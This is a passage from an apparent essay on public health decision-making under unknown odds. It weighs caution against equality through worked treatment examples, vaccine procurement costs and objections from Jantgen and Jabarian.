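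In their view, a planner should improve people's prospects and how their lives actually turn out, and reduce inequality in both. They add that unknown odds can themselves make a person's prospects worse. A planner may therefore give up some other benefits to spare people from unknown odds, and should care whether a few people bear most of this burden.

Their health example involves two strangers, Ann and Bea, who will go blind without treatment. A life with blindness scores 50 and a life with full sight scores 80. A familiar treatment has a 50% chance of curing each of them, so its expected score is 65. A new treatment has a chance of somewhere between 25% and 75%, so its expected score is between 57.5 and 72.5. Suppose the planner uses Hurwicz's rule with a weight of 0.6 on the lower figure. The new treatment then scores 0.6 × 57.5 + 0.4 × 72.5 = 63.5 for each woman. This is 1.5 points below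 the familiar treatment, so the planner should choose the familiar one even if its side effects lower each woman's score by one point.

Caution and equality are often reasons to choose the same treatment. Suppose a new treatment will cure one woman and leave the other blind, and nobody knows either woman's odds of being cured. A treatment that gives each woman partial sight avoids both the unknown odds and the inequality. The planner should give up more benefit for it than either reason alone would justify.

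The two aims conflict when the planner must choose between a treatment that cures both women or neither and one that cures exactly one of them. Each woman faces the same unknown odds either way. Equality favours the first treatment because it gives them the same fate, but a cautious planner would prefer the second, which guarantees a combined score of 130 when the first could produce either 160 or 100. Dividing a population between two treatments offers a similar guarantee. Jantgen (2021), in *How we ought to choose when uncertainty aversion conflicts with avoiding inequality*, argues that equality should prevail in such conflicts, and that even a cautious planner should choose as if she were not cautious. That seems reasonable for two patients but is harder to accept for a whole community, where sharing the same fate could mean that everyone dies.

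In the swine flu case, both aims favoured the larger purchase, because a limited supply would have left some people unprotected in a severe pandemic. But the same £1.2 billion could have bought 60,000 years of healthy life for patients with familiar diseases, at £20,000 each, the lower of the thresholds that Britain then used to judge new treatments. A fair policy has to count these patients too, because they lose care when a planner pays extra to avoid unknown odds.

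Jabarian (2020), in *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, objects that avoiding unknown odds can leave a patient worse off. He imagines a two-dose treatment in which each dose is like drawing a ball from an urn and putting it back, and the patient is cured if the two colours match. An urn known to be half red and half black gives a match 50% of the time. If the share of red balls is an unknown p, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below 50% and is 68% if p is 0.8. Someone who avoids the unknown urn at each draw therefore ends up with the worse treatment.

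Few real treatments work like this, because two "failures" would have to produce a cure. A closer medical case might be a patient who needs two pieces of donated tissue that match each other, from a large bank whose mix of tissue types nobody has recorded. But the objection still applies only to a planner who judges each step separately. If she applies Hurwicz's rule to the whole treatment, the unknown bank offers between a 50% and 100% chance of a match and the known one offers exactly 50%, so she chooses the unknown bank if she gives any weight to the best case. As with Elga's two drugs, she avoids the problem by evaluating the complete plan.

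Jabarian's other, more troubling objection is that if Ann understands that the odds are unknown and is willing to accept that, a planner has no good reason to impose caution on her and deprive her of a possible gain. This seems right for Ann's own treatment, but a government buying vaccine has to make one choice for everyone without knowing each person's attitude. Experiments suggest that many people dislike unknown odds, many are indifferent, and few seek them out, so mild caution is a reasonable compromise.

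A government could also ask the public. In Canada, 62% of the panellists surveyed after the forums thought the risks of animal transplants outweighed the benefits, compared with 29% of people in the telephone survey. Neither group had to say how much benefit they would give up to avoid a risk of unknown size, which a cautious planner needs to know.
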